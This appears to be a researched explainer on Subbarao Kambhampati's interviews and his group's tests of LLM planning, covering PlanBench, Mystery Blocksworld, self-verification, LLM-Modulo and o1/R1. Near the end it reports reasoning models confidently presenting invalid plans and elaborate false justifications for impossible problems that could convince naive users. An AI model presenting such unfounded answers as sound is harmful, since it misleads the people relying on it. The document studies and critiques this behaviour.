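# Subbarao Kambhampati's podcast interviews on AI reasoning, planning and risk

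## Who is Subbarao Kambhampati, and which interviews has he given?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out which actions will reach a goal from a given starting point. Since 2022 his research group has also tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can plan. He has argued in papers, lectures and several long podcast interviews that LLMs' fluent answers are poor evidence of reasoning, and that something outside the model should check those answers before anyone relies on them.

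### Career

According to the curriculum vitae on his university page (Kambhampati, 2024), Kambhampati earned a degree in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, in 1983 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Maryland in 1989. He spent two years at Stanford, then joined Arizona State in 1991 and has stayed there. His earliest journal paper, from 1986, is about finding paths for mobile robots. For the next two decades he worked mostly on planning programs. He studied how to adapt an old plan to a new problem, recast planning as a different kind of search, and estimate with little computation how far a situation is from the goal.

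Later he turned to what he calls human-aware AI, in which a robot that shares a task with a person has to plan around what that person expects and explain itself when it does something else. On his homepage, Kambhampati jokes that after years of work on autonomous machines he noticed people and found them "fun to keep around." Human-aware AI was the subject of his 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, which he led from 2016 to 2018.

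Kambhampati's work on language models grew out of his work on planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), on which he is the senior author, turned the puzzles of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, into a test for language models. The same group's follow-up, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-4, the best model they tried, produced correct plans about 12% of the time on average. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 2025 publications from the group on OpenAI's o1, on prompts that tell a model to think between actions, and on whether models can check their own answers.

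Kambhampati has spent more than thirty years working on programs that solve planning problems, and he has a strict idea of what solving one means. He also has a professional stake in the older methods, so a listener could reasonably be more skeptical of his claims. There is less reason to doubt the test results than his opinions, because a program marks the answers in those tests.

### The interviews

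Most of what Kambhampati has said on the subject in conversation is in four long interviews. The earliest is The Gradient's *Planning, Reasoning, and Interpretability in the Age of LLMs* (2024). Its first 54 minutes cover explanation, tacit knowledge and the history of planning, before the outline reaches the heading "LLMs do not perform reasoning".

Five months later he appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast and YouTube channel, where the models were the topic from the third minute on. The podcast version is MLST's *LLMs don't reason, they memorize* (2024). He returned in January 2025 for MLST's *Do o1 models search?* (2025), about o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to write out a long passage of working before it answers. The latest of the four interviews is an April 2026 episode of *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast by two AI researchers, Shwartz-Ziv and Roush.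 The longest item on its timeline, at about eleven minutes, was an experiment on whether a model's written working means what it appears to mean. AI safety and existential risk together took up six of the 72 minutes.

| Date | Show | Host | Length | Main subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | The Gradient Podcast, episode 110 | Daniel Bashir | 1h59 | Explanation, the history of planning, why LLMs do not reason | Timed outline and reading list |
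| 29 July 2024 | MLST | Tim Scarfe | 1h42 | Whether LLMs reason, and how to pair them with outside checkers | Description, chapters, list of references |
| 23 January 2025 | MLST, *Do o1 models search?* | Tim Scarfe | 1h32 | How o1 probably works, what it costs, where it fails | Description, chapters, references and a linked transcript |
| 29 April 2026 | The Information Bottleneck, *Reasoning Models and Planning* | Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush | 1h12 | Reasoning models, their intermediate text, safety | Summary and detailed timeline |

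(One podcast directory gives the January 2025 episode as 2h32. Its last listed chapter starts at 1:26, which fits the shorter figure.)

His other interviews include a conversation with Lev Gonick, Arizona State University's chief information officer, which opens the university's video series *AI in action*. He also lectures often. His invited workshop talk in July, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (Kambhampati, 2026), covered two of the subjects of the April interview.

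As the last column of the table shows, only the January 2025 show notes link a transcript. For the other three interviews, the public notes show which subjects came up and roughly when, but not how Kambhampati put his views or what he conceded when the host pushed back. The chapter title "LLMs are n-gram models on steroids", for example, may be his phrase, but it could also be the editor's. His papers and essays are a safer source for his exact position, and they discuss many of the same subjects.

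The description of the July 2024 episode is much milder than its titles. On the podcast feed, the title says that LLMs don't reason, they memorize. On YouTube, MLST called the episode *CHATGPT DOESN'T REASON!* (2024), followed by "Top scientist bombshell" in brackets. Both versions have the same description, in which Kambhampati argues that language models are impressive and useful, especially for creative tasks, but have fundamental limitations in logical reasoning and cannot guarantee that their outputs are correct. He wants to combine them with external verification.

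The claim that models memorize and the claim that they can't guarantee correct answers need different evidence. One viewer commented under the video that Claude had decoded a biography written in a Caesar cipher, where every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The viewer tried three different shifts without telling the model which one, and got a perfect answer each time. If that is right, it counts against memorization, since the web is unlikely to contain that text in every possible shift. It doesn't count against the claim about guarantees, because three correct answers don't guarantee a fourth.

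### Predicting text and solving a planning problem

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on a very large amount of text, then train it to answer requests helpfully.

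That procedure doesn't require the answer to be true or a plan to work. A network might still learn to do something internally that amounts to planning, if that helps it predict. Testing whether it has learned this requires a task with clear right and wrong answers.

Many planning tasks fail that test. A model asked to plan a wedding will produce a sensible list of steps, such as booking the venue, sending the invitations and ordering the cake. It is hard to say whether the plan is correct, because nobody executes it as written and the reader fills in the gaps. Valmeekam and colleagues complain in the 2023 paper that human judges tend to give plausible plans of this kind the benefit of the doubt even when they could not be carried out.

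So the group uses classical planning, in which chance plays no part. A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment. The domain lists the possible kinds of facts and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

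In symbols, write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is legal in state s when every fact in pre(a) is also in s. Taking it produces the new state

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: cross out what the action ends, then write in what it brings about. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is legal when its turn comes and every goal fact holds at the end.

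A program can check this without understanding the subject. It starts from the initial list of facts, looks up the preconditions of the first action, updates the list, and moves on to the second. If a precondition is missing, it stops and reports which one. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Kambhampati's group uses an existing program called VAL to do this. Any program or person that checks whether a proposed answer is correct is a verifier, a word he uses in nearly everything he says about language models.

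Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible states grows very quickly as objects are added. A verifier can therefore be simple even when the planning problem is hard. But VAL only checks a plan against the rules that somebody wrote down. If those rules leave out that the floor is wet, a robot following a valid plan can still slip and fall.

### Blocksworld, worked through

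Blocksworld is the standard toy example. Coloured blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a single hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down a block on the table, stack a held block on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. To pick up or unstack a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning nothing sits on it. The hand can stack a held block only on a clear block.

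Take three blocks. At the start the yellow block sits on the red one, the red block is on the table, the blue block is on the table by itself, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. This plan works:

| Step | Move | What the verifier looks for | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | Yellow is on red and clear; hand empty | Hand holds yellow; red becomes clear |
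| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Blue is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds blue |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue is on yellow and clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds red |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | Hand holds red; blue is clear | Red is on blue; hand empty |

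After step 6 both goal facts are on the list, so the plan is valid. A plan that started with "pick up red" would fail at the first step because yellow is on top of red, and the verifier could report that reason.

Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s. It has two goals, and tackling them one at a time fails in either order. If red goes on blue first, it has to come off again before blue can go onto yellow. If blue goes onto yellow first, with nothing else moved, red is stuck at the bottom of the pile. A planner has to account for this interaction between the goals before it commits to a move.

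Even so, Blocksworld isn't hard for anyone who knows to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. But the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly, from 13 with three blocks to 501 with five and almost 59 million with ten, so a program that had only stored answers would soon lack the ones it needed.

PlanBench is a benchmark that tests language models on such problems. Software generates a random problem and translates it from formal notation into plain English. The prompt gives the rules, one solved example and the new problem. The software then translates the model's reply back into formal notation and passes it to the verifier. If the software can't extract a plan from the reply, the reply counts as wrong. The benchmark's eight tasks include producing a plan, finding an optimal one, predicting what a given plan will do, and repairing a plan after something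 unexpected happens. The benchmark contained roughly 26,000 prompts across two domains, Blocksworld and logistics.

A plan has to be valid to be marked correct, but it can include unnecessary moves. In one example that Valmeekam and colleagues print, four moves would have been enough. GPT-4 used six because it unnecessarily took a red block off a blue one and put it on the table, but the verifier still accepted the plan. Only the separate optimal-planning task penalises extra moves like these.

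Blocksworld has been in textbooks for decades, and web training data contains many solutions to it, so a model could solve it by recall instead of planning. PlanBench therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps every rule but renames the actions and facts. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and a block that sits on another "craves" it.

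Call the red block object A, the blue one B and the yellow one C. The problem above now starts with C craving A, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C. The same six steps solve it:

1. Feast object C from object A.
2. Succumb object C.
3. Attack object B.
4. Overcome object B from object C.
5. Attack object A.
6. Overcome object A from object B.

The prompt is meant to read like nonsense, but it still states every rule in full, such as that one may attack an object only if it is a province and a planet and there is harmony. A second version replaces the misleading words with random strings of letters and digits, in case the associations of words like "attack" cause the trouble. People would find either version harder than the original, at least until they wrote out a key. A conventional planning program performs exactly as before, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.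 The language models that the group tested in 2023 did far worse once the names changed, and much of Kambhampati's argument in the 2024 interviews rests on that drop.

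## Why did he say in 2024 that language models do not reason?

In 2024 Kambhampati thought that a language model answers a reasoning question by assembling text that resembles its training data. He argued that a right answer doesn't refute this, because the answer, or something close to it, may have been in the training data. So his group changed the problems so that matching the training data wouldn't help, and the scores collapsed. He makes this case in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, an essay from March 2024, between the two interviews. The Gradient's outline of its February interview follows the same order, from the claim to "How to show LLMs aren't reasoning" and then to external verifiers.

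The evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models, so the scores below are out of date. By September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had moved on to testing o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

### "N-gram models on steroids"

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". In a footnote, he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model, meaning it predicted each token from the previous 3,000.

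A model that predicts the next word from the previous 3,000 tokens can't be built by counting which words follow each context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^3000 possible contexts, a number with about 14,000 digits, and almost none of them occur in any training set. The network therefore has to produce sensible completions for contexts that weren't in its training data. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which looks up an exact record, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word from pieces of many texts. It can therefore produce something new, but it can also garble text that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

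Calling the model a 3001-gram model does not alone show that it can't reason. Anything that writes one token at a time based on the text so far counts as a 3001-gram model in this sense, including a program that first works out the answer by logic. Whether the model reasons depends on what the network computes between reading the text and writing the next token. One viewer of the July interview made the same point in a comment on Machine Learning Street Talk's video. The show later devoted an episode to the question, *Is ChatGPT an N-gram model on steroids?*, in which the DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen discussed a way of describing such models' predictions with n-gram statistics.

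Liron Shapira also began with the n-gram claim when he replied to the July interview on 28 November 2024, in a three-hour episode of Doom Debates, his podcast warning of human extinction from AI. The published chapter list for *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk* (Shapira, 2024) has headings and times but no arguments. He then covered nearly everything else in the interview, spending the longest on block stacking (28 minutes) and on reasoning versus approximate retrieval (26 minutes).

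Kambhampati's argument about computing time is better than the slogan. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, the slides for an April 2024 talk, Kambhampati (2024) points out that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. A program that really solves planning problems has to search longer on harder ones. A language model will answer an undecidable question, one that no algorithm can settle in every case, as quickly as a trivial one, so it must be guessing.

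That argument seems right for a model that answers immediately. It is weaker for a model that writes out its working first, because writing more text involves more computation. Kambhampati dismisses this objection in one line of his slides, writing that asking models to "pause" changes nothing. In a 2024 study of chain-of-thought prompting, his group found that worked examples helped mainly on problems very similar to the examples.

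### The manhole cover

Interviewers used to ask job candidates why manhole covers are round, and one good answer is that a round cover can't fall through its own hole. Kambhampati accepts that the question may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it. Now that it is in every question bank, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied one. A language model, which unlike the candidate doesn't have "a life on the side", has been trained on all of them, so its good answer is weak evidence that it can reason.

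The same difficulty arises with logic. If Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Cal, then Ann is older than Cal. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows logically from them, and reasoning, in this view, means getting from the facts to their closure. But the web contains both facts and conclusions that follow from them. Kambhampati argues that if some page already states that Ann is older than Cal, a model can retrieve the sentence and look as if it had derived it.

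A viewer also disputed this in the comments on Machine Learning Street Talk's video, reporting that Claude easily handled chains of this kind with random strings for names. This is the right sort of test, because nobody had written about those strings before, so Claude couldn't have retrieved a stored conclusion. But it is one anonymous report without counts, and a chain of comparisons has only one path to follow, whereas a planner must choose among many.

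Besides retrieving answers, a model can appear to reason by using a statistical shortcut. Kambhampati's slides illustrate this with a thought experiment about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The solver gets a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with three ways to satisfy each condition, and must decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Nearly all random problems with few conditions per variable have a solution, but the share drops abruptly to almost none at a little over four conditions per variable. If a network were trained on an enormous number of random examples, Kambhampati expects it would learn to divide the number of conditions by the number of variables rather than discover a search procedure. It would then be right almost every time without solving any of the problems.

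All this supports a weaker claim than the one in the July episode's title, that models memorize. If a right answer can't show that the model reasoned, it can't show that the model remembered either. The same applies to people. Another commenter recalled memorizing the epsilon-delta proof in calculus without understanding it, and noted that people can memorize the steps of an argument as easily as its conclusion.

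### What happened when the names changed

Mystery Blocksworld was meant to settle the matter. The idea is older than language models. Drew McDermott put disguised puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing planners weren't relying on knowledge of particular domains. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks, in plain English, and counted the valid plans:

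| Version | No example in the prompt | One example | One example with its working annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 210 (35%) | 206 (34%) | 214 (36%) |
| Mystery, misleading words | 1 (0.2%) | 26 (4%) | 54 (9%) |
| Mystery, random strings | 0 | 12 (2%) | – |

They concluded that GPT-4's successes were probably pattern matching, since reasoning should survive a change of names.

On ordinary Blocksworld, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan. On the disguised version, Kambhampati reports a preliminary study in which all five participants succeeded. Each got $10, plus another $15 if their plan worked. He explains that humans have a System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought, and will use it if they are paid to.

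Five successes out of five show that motivated people clearly do better on these problems than GPT-4 did. At GPT-4's best rate, 9%, five successes in a row would happen about once in 170,000 tries. But five people are too few to show that the disguise makes the problems no harder for people. A true success rate of little more than half would also produce five out of five fairly often, and Kambhampati doesn't say which disguise they faced or how long they took.

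Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of discussion of AI, thought the test was unfair to the models. One complained that the disguised prompts are ungrammatical as well as unfamiliar, and that the version with random strings would be horrendous for a human. The same commenter was unsure whether a disguise in normal English would raise the models' scores.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the problems in the formal notation that planning programs read. Every block and action kept its familiar name, but GPT-4 still fell from 210 correct plans to 106, so an awkward format can lower the score a good deal even when the names aren't disguised. When they disguised the names in this notation, GPT-4 fell from 106 correct plans to 3 without an example, and from 75 to 17 with one. Bad grammar can't explain that drop, because formal notation has no English grammar to mangle.

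Another LessWrong commenter challenged one puzzle that Kambhampati had given to *The New York Times* as an example of something models get wrong. It is the three-block problem worked through above, where block C starts on A and B starts on the table, but now A must be stacked on B and B on C without moving C. That is impossible because A is stuck underneath C. The commenter found the puzzle's wording needlessly hard to parse, rewrote it as separate lines, and reported that Claude Opus then had no trouble.

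Someone else in the discussion gave Claude 3 Opus the original wording and also got the correct verdict, "impossible". But Claude's explanation wrongly claimed that putting B on top of C would require moving C, when C can stay where it is. Anyone who checked only the verdict would have missed the error. The exchange shows that one failure on one phrasing is weak evidence, and Kambhampati was unwise to offer a newspaper that kind of evidence when he had 600 problems and a verifier.

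The results on the 600 problems show that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, but not that it did nothing except retrieval. A system could reason with the help of familiar meanings and fail without them. The 54 valid Mystery plans are also hard to explain as recall, although some may be lucky imitations of the example in the prompt.

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions. It then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, while the untuned model, given one example, had solved 6. Kambhampati describes his group's fine-tuning experiments as showing no significant improvement, which is odd given that the score rose twentyfold, though only to 20%. His more important argument is that fine-tuning only converts planning into memory, so success wouldn't prove that the model can plan. If that covers every kind of training, no trained system could ever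 pass. The claim is testable only if he would accept success on disguised or much larger problems as evidence against it.

### Ciphers

Kambhampati seems to have made a similar argument with ciphers in the July interview. Machine Learning Street Talk's reference list includes ROT13, the Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, which people online have long used to hide spoilers. Text in other shifts is much rarer. A model that had learned the procedure should handle any shift, while one that had only memorized examples should do well with 13 and worse with the others.

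Shapira gave the subject 17 minutes. The viewer who had Claude decode a biography avoided a shift of 13 on purpose, and ChatGPT also decoded it, with some errors. In April 2026 the programmer and author Al Sweigart reported in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that even fast models without extended thinking could read such text. The test message he printed used a shift of 13, though, so the viewer's less formal test is more telling. If the viewer's report is right, the cipher claim was already out of date for the best models when the interview appeared. That result doesn't carry over to planning, because decoding applies a fixed rule to one letter at a time, with no search and no goals that interfere with each other.

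### Can a model check its own work?

Kambhampati thinks a language model that can't reliably write a plan can't reliably check one either. "LLMs can only guess, they cannot verify," he told Analytics India Magazine in April 2024. Several research groups had reported that models improve their answers by criticizing them, and checking is usually easier than solving. In his view, that advantage holds for a program that works through the problem, but a language model relies on approximate retrieval both when it writes a plan and when it checks one.

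Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4 with 100 problems of each kind. They used the two block puzzles, the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph coloring, where no two linked points may share a color. After GPT-4 proposed an answer, they asked it in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct and, if not, what was wrong. They then sent the criticism back to GPT-4 with the whole history of attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4 as the critic with a sound verifier. They also tried giving no criticism and asking the same question up to 15 times, until the verifier accepted an answer.

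| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports the first error | Same question repeated, verifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Checking made things worse because GPT-4 kept rejecting right answers. In a separate count, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. After rejecting a good answer, it went on to a worse one, until the rounds ran out. Its verdicts on colorings were right 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a checker that always answered "wrong".

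In Blocksworld, his own group's favorite puzzle, self-checking raised GPT-4's score by 15 points. Kambhampati writes in the essay, citing preliminary versions of this study, that performance worsens with self-verification, and the April slides say that models can't self-verify. The Blocksworld result conflicts with both statements, since GPT-4 could check its own plans there to some extent. (The published error counts for Blocksworld don't add up, because 88 mistakes are listed but the accuracy implies 141. On either figure, GPT-4 rejected far fewer good plans there than in the disguised version.) That GPT-4 checked best where the words were familiar fits the rest of the evidence.

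Stechly and colleagues also stress that the content of the criticism hardly mattered, since just asking again did about as well. But it did matter in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 87% when the verifier named the first error and 60% when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong.

People who coach a model can hide all this. A user who knows the answer and keeps asking "are you sure?" until the model gives it has done the verifying. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

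### What he granted, and LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati says near the start of the April slides, "I come to leverage LLMs, not to lament them". He grants that models are good at suggesting ideas, at style, and at supplying background knowledge that older AI programs could get only from experts, though the knowledge models supply is not guaranteed to be correct.

Some evidence supports the part about ideas. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planning program that starts from a draft and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with these drafts, compared with 15.8 from an empty draft and 20 from a random one. The advantage disappeared when the names were disguised. The drafts helped people less than they helped LPG. The 48 participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions were no more accurate and no faster than the 49 who didn't, and three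 of the 48 accepted incorrect plans.

Kambhampati's proposal, LLM-Modulo, turns this division of labor into a loop:

1. A prompt sets out the problem and the format for the answer.
2. The language model proposes a candidate plan.
3. A translator, which can be the same model, puts the plan into a form that the checking programs can read.
4. A bank of critics examines it. Some check correctness, such as whether every precondition holds. Others judge style, such as whether a person would find the plan strange, and here a language model may serve as critic.
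5. If all the critics accept, the system outputs the plan and stops. Otherwise a controller combines their complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it reaches a limit. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), which applies the loop to travel planning, sets the limit at ten rounds.

A person helps write down the rules once for each domain and may clarify each new problem, but takes no part in the loop. This avoids the Clever Hans effect, in which a questioner unknowingly cues the right answer.

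*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which Kambhampati wrote with seven co-authors, takes one of its case studies from the earlier GPT-4 experiments. The researchers picked 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and sent it the errors a verifier found, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41, after fewer than four rounds on average. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 5 of 50.

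*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the critics make the system sound, meaning that it outputs only plans that pass. Whether it is complete, meaning that it finds a plan when one exists, depends on the model's guesses, which can keep failing on the same problem. In the self-verification study, asking GPT-4 repeatedly solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems. On the rest, it never produced a valid plan for the verifier to accept. If it had had the same 40% chance on every problem, 15 independent tries would have solved 1 − 0.6^15 of them, or over 99.9%.

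Kambhampati would not replace the language model with a planner, because a planner gives guarantees only for problems that someone has expressed in the planner's language, while people can put any problem to a language model. Similarly, he prefers verifiers to complete solvers because a system can combine several partial checks even when no single program could solve the whole task.

But the guarantee covers only what the critics check. Style critics are unreliable. When his group had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, look for undesirable robot behavior in videos, it caught 69% of the cases, and only 62% of its complaints were valid. Correctness critics need code, and in the travel-planning work, language models wrote some of that code and listed which critics to have, with light human supervision. A mistake there would let bad plans be certified as correct, so someone still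 has to check the critics.

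## What did he think o1 and later reasoning models changed?

Kambhampati accepted that o1 could do things that earlier language models could not. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), on which he is the senior author, described the older models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. He still denied that anyone could rely on o1's plans without checking them.

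According to the description of the January 2025 interview, *Do o1 models search?*, o1 probably uses reinforcement learning in much the same way as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go.

### The AlphaGo conjecture

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a reward if it goes well, and becomes more likely to do it again. AlphaGo learned which moves tend to win this way. During a game, it also searched, playing out many possible continuations before choosing a move.

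OpenAI had published very little about o1. Its announcement mentioned reinforcement learning and a private chain of thought (intermediate tokens that the user never sees), and the company threatened to cut off anyone who tried to extract those tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed at the rest in an appendix that they labeled as speculation. They asked what would replace AlphaGo's moves and wins if someone rebuilt it on top of a language model. The third column below lists their guesses, and the last column shows what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed about its own reasoning model, R1, in the month the interview appeared.

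| | AlphaGo | o1, as his group guessed | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move | Placing a stone | Writing a stretch of intermediate tokens | Writing the next token |
| Sign of success | Winning the game | Reaching the known answer to a training problem | Reaching the known answer, in the right format |
| What training teaches | Which moves tend to win | Which stretches tend to lead to right answers | To favor whatever text led to right answers |
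| Search during use | Yes | Probably something similar | None |

DeepSeek's method is simple enough to work through. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each training question. For math, a program compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Each answer gets a reward r, and the algorithm computes how far that answer beat the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

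Training makes the text of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. The steps leading to an answer are not graded. On AIME, an American high school math competition, a version that DeepSeek trained only this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

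DeepSeek's method was close to the guess about rewards but not to the guess about search. DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style tree search early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that it gave up partly because the search needs a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was hard to train. This doesn't settle how OpenAI built o1, but it does show that a model can do about as well on Kambhampati's test without the search, since DeepSeek's R1 solved 97% of his Blocksworld problems and o1 solved 98%.

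In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) wrote that R1 has the same architecture as any other language model and produces every token in the same way. Six months earlier, Kambhampati's group had called o1 fundamentally different in nature from its predecessors.

### How o1 did on his tests

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on the 600 Blocksworld problems they had given GPT-4, then on harder ones. The column for older models shows the best score any of them achieved.

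| Test | Problems | Older models | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 600 | 4.3% | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, new random strings | 600 | – | 3.5% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 200 | – | – | 94% |
| Logistics, disguised | 200 | – | – | 52% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | – | 0.9% | 23.6% |
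| Sokoban | 55 | 0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

The most notable result was on Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview solved more than half the problems after two years of new models had barely improved the scores. The group also tested it with new random strings as names, in case OpenAI had trained o1 on the published ones. It scored lower still, but the group had also changed the prompt format, so the drop doesn't show that o1 had seen the old version.

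The longer Blocksworld problems need at least 20 moves, and most of the 26 that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. A solver can always undo a move in Blocksworld, but in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner.

The group also took 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems and made their goals impossible. o1-preview labeled 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan without explanation for 19, and gave a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random strings, it labeled only 16% as impossible. It also labeled 11.5% of the solvable disguised problems impossible, a mistake older models almost never made because they almost never labeled any problem impossible.

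Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the Blocksworld and logistics sets that the group timed. It took 0.12 seconds per problem on a personal computer, at practically no cost. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on ordinary Blocksworld and 111 on the version with random strings. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and the group spent over $4,000 on its experiments with the o1 models. The complaint about price went out of date within months, because R1 cost $2.07 per 100 problems, a twentieth as much as o1-preview.

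If o1-preview were running a conventional search, it should have used more intermediate tokens on problems where a search has to examine more states. Its token count didn't follow the number of states, which is some evidence against a conventional search. But Blocksworld is a poor test of this, because a model that knows to put every block on the table first hardly needs to search.

Kambhampati again proposed LLM-Modulo, which runs a model in a loop with a verifier. With o1-preview in the loop, the score on the longer Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. The Sokoban score rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The verifier was therefore still useful with a stronger model, but the loop raised the cost of the Blocksworld set from $52 to $139. For some tasks, a cheap model with a verifier was enough. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier scored 97% for $2.48,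 while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

### Fractal intelligence

The January interview opens with "fractal intelligence", which the show notes explain as models working brilliantly sometimes and failing unpredictably. A fractal's edge stays jagged however closely one looks at it. If the boundary between what a model can and can't do is similar, its success on one problem is weak evidence that it will solve another, even one that looks almost the same to a person.

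This is only partly true of o1-preview. It did worse on longer plans and on disguised names, and anyone could use that pattern to decide when to distrust it. But the pattern didn't show whether a particular plan was valid. Someone who gave it a disguised problem with four blocks had roughly even odds of getting a valid plan, and it presented invalid plans as confidently as valid ones.

That is why it matters whether AI amplifies a person's intelligence or makes decisions autonomously, the other distinction in *Do o1 models search?*. A programmer who asks for ten suggestions and discards four bad ones still saves time, but in a domain like Sokoban, a system that acts on all ten may be unable to undo the four mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that nobody should deploy a general reasoning system in safety-critical settings, or where mistakes are irreversible, while it still confidently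 produces wrong plans.

Keeping a person involved is a useful safeguard only if that person can tell good plans from bad ones. On impossible problems, reasoning models produced plans with elaborate false justifications, and Kambhampati and colleagues worried that these would convince naive users.

### The verifier moves into training

By the April 2026 interview, reasoning models were ordinary products, and Kambhampati had a more general account of them. According to the summary of *Reasoning Models and Planning*, o1 and R1 moved the verifier from inference, when someone uses the model, into post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text.

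In the 2025 article, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that R1's training has the same parts as LLM-Modulo, with the model guessing and a program checking, except that the result of each check is used to update the model's weights. After enough rounds, the model's first guess is usually good, and the company can sell the model without the verifier. They call this compiling the verifier's signal into the generator, or "train-time LLM-Modulo". It works only if the model already gets some answers right, which is why it learned nothing from the 16 wrong answers above.

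This part of his view seems right and is close to a plain description of what DeepSeek did. It also explains why the guarantee is lost, since a verifier that ran during training did not check the answer the user is reading.

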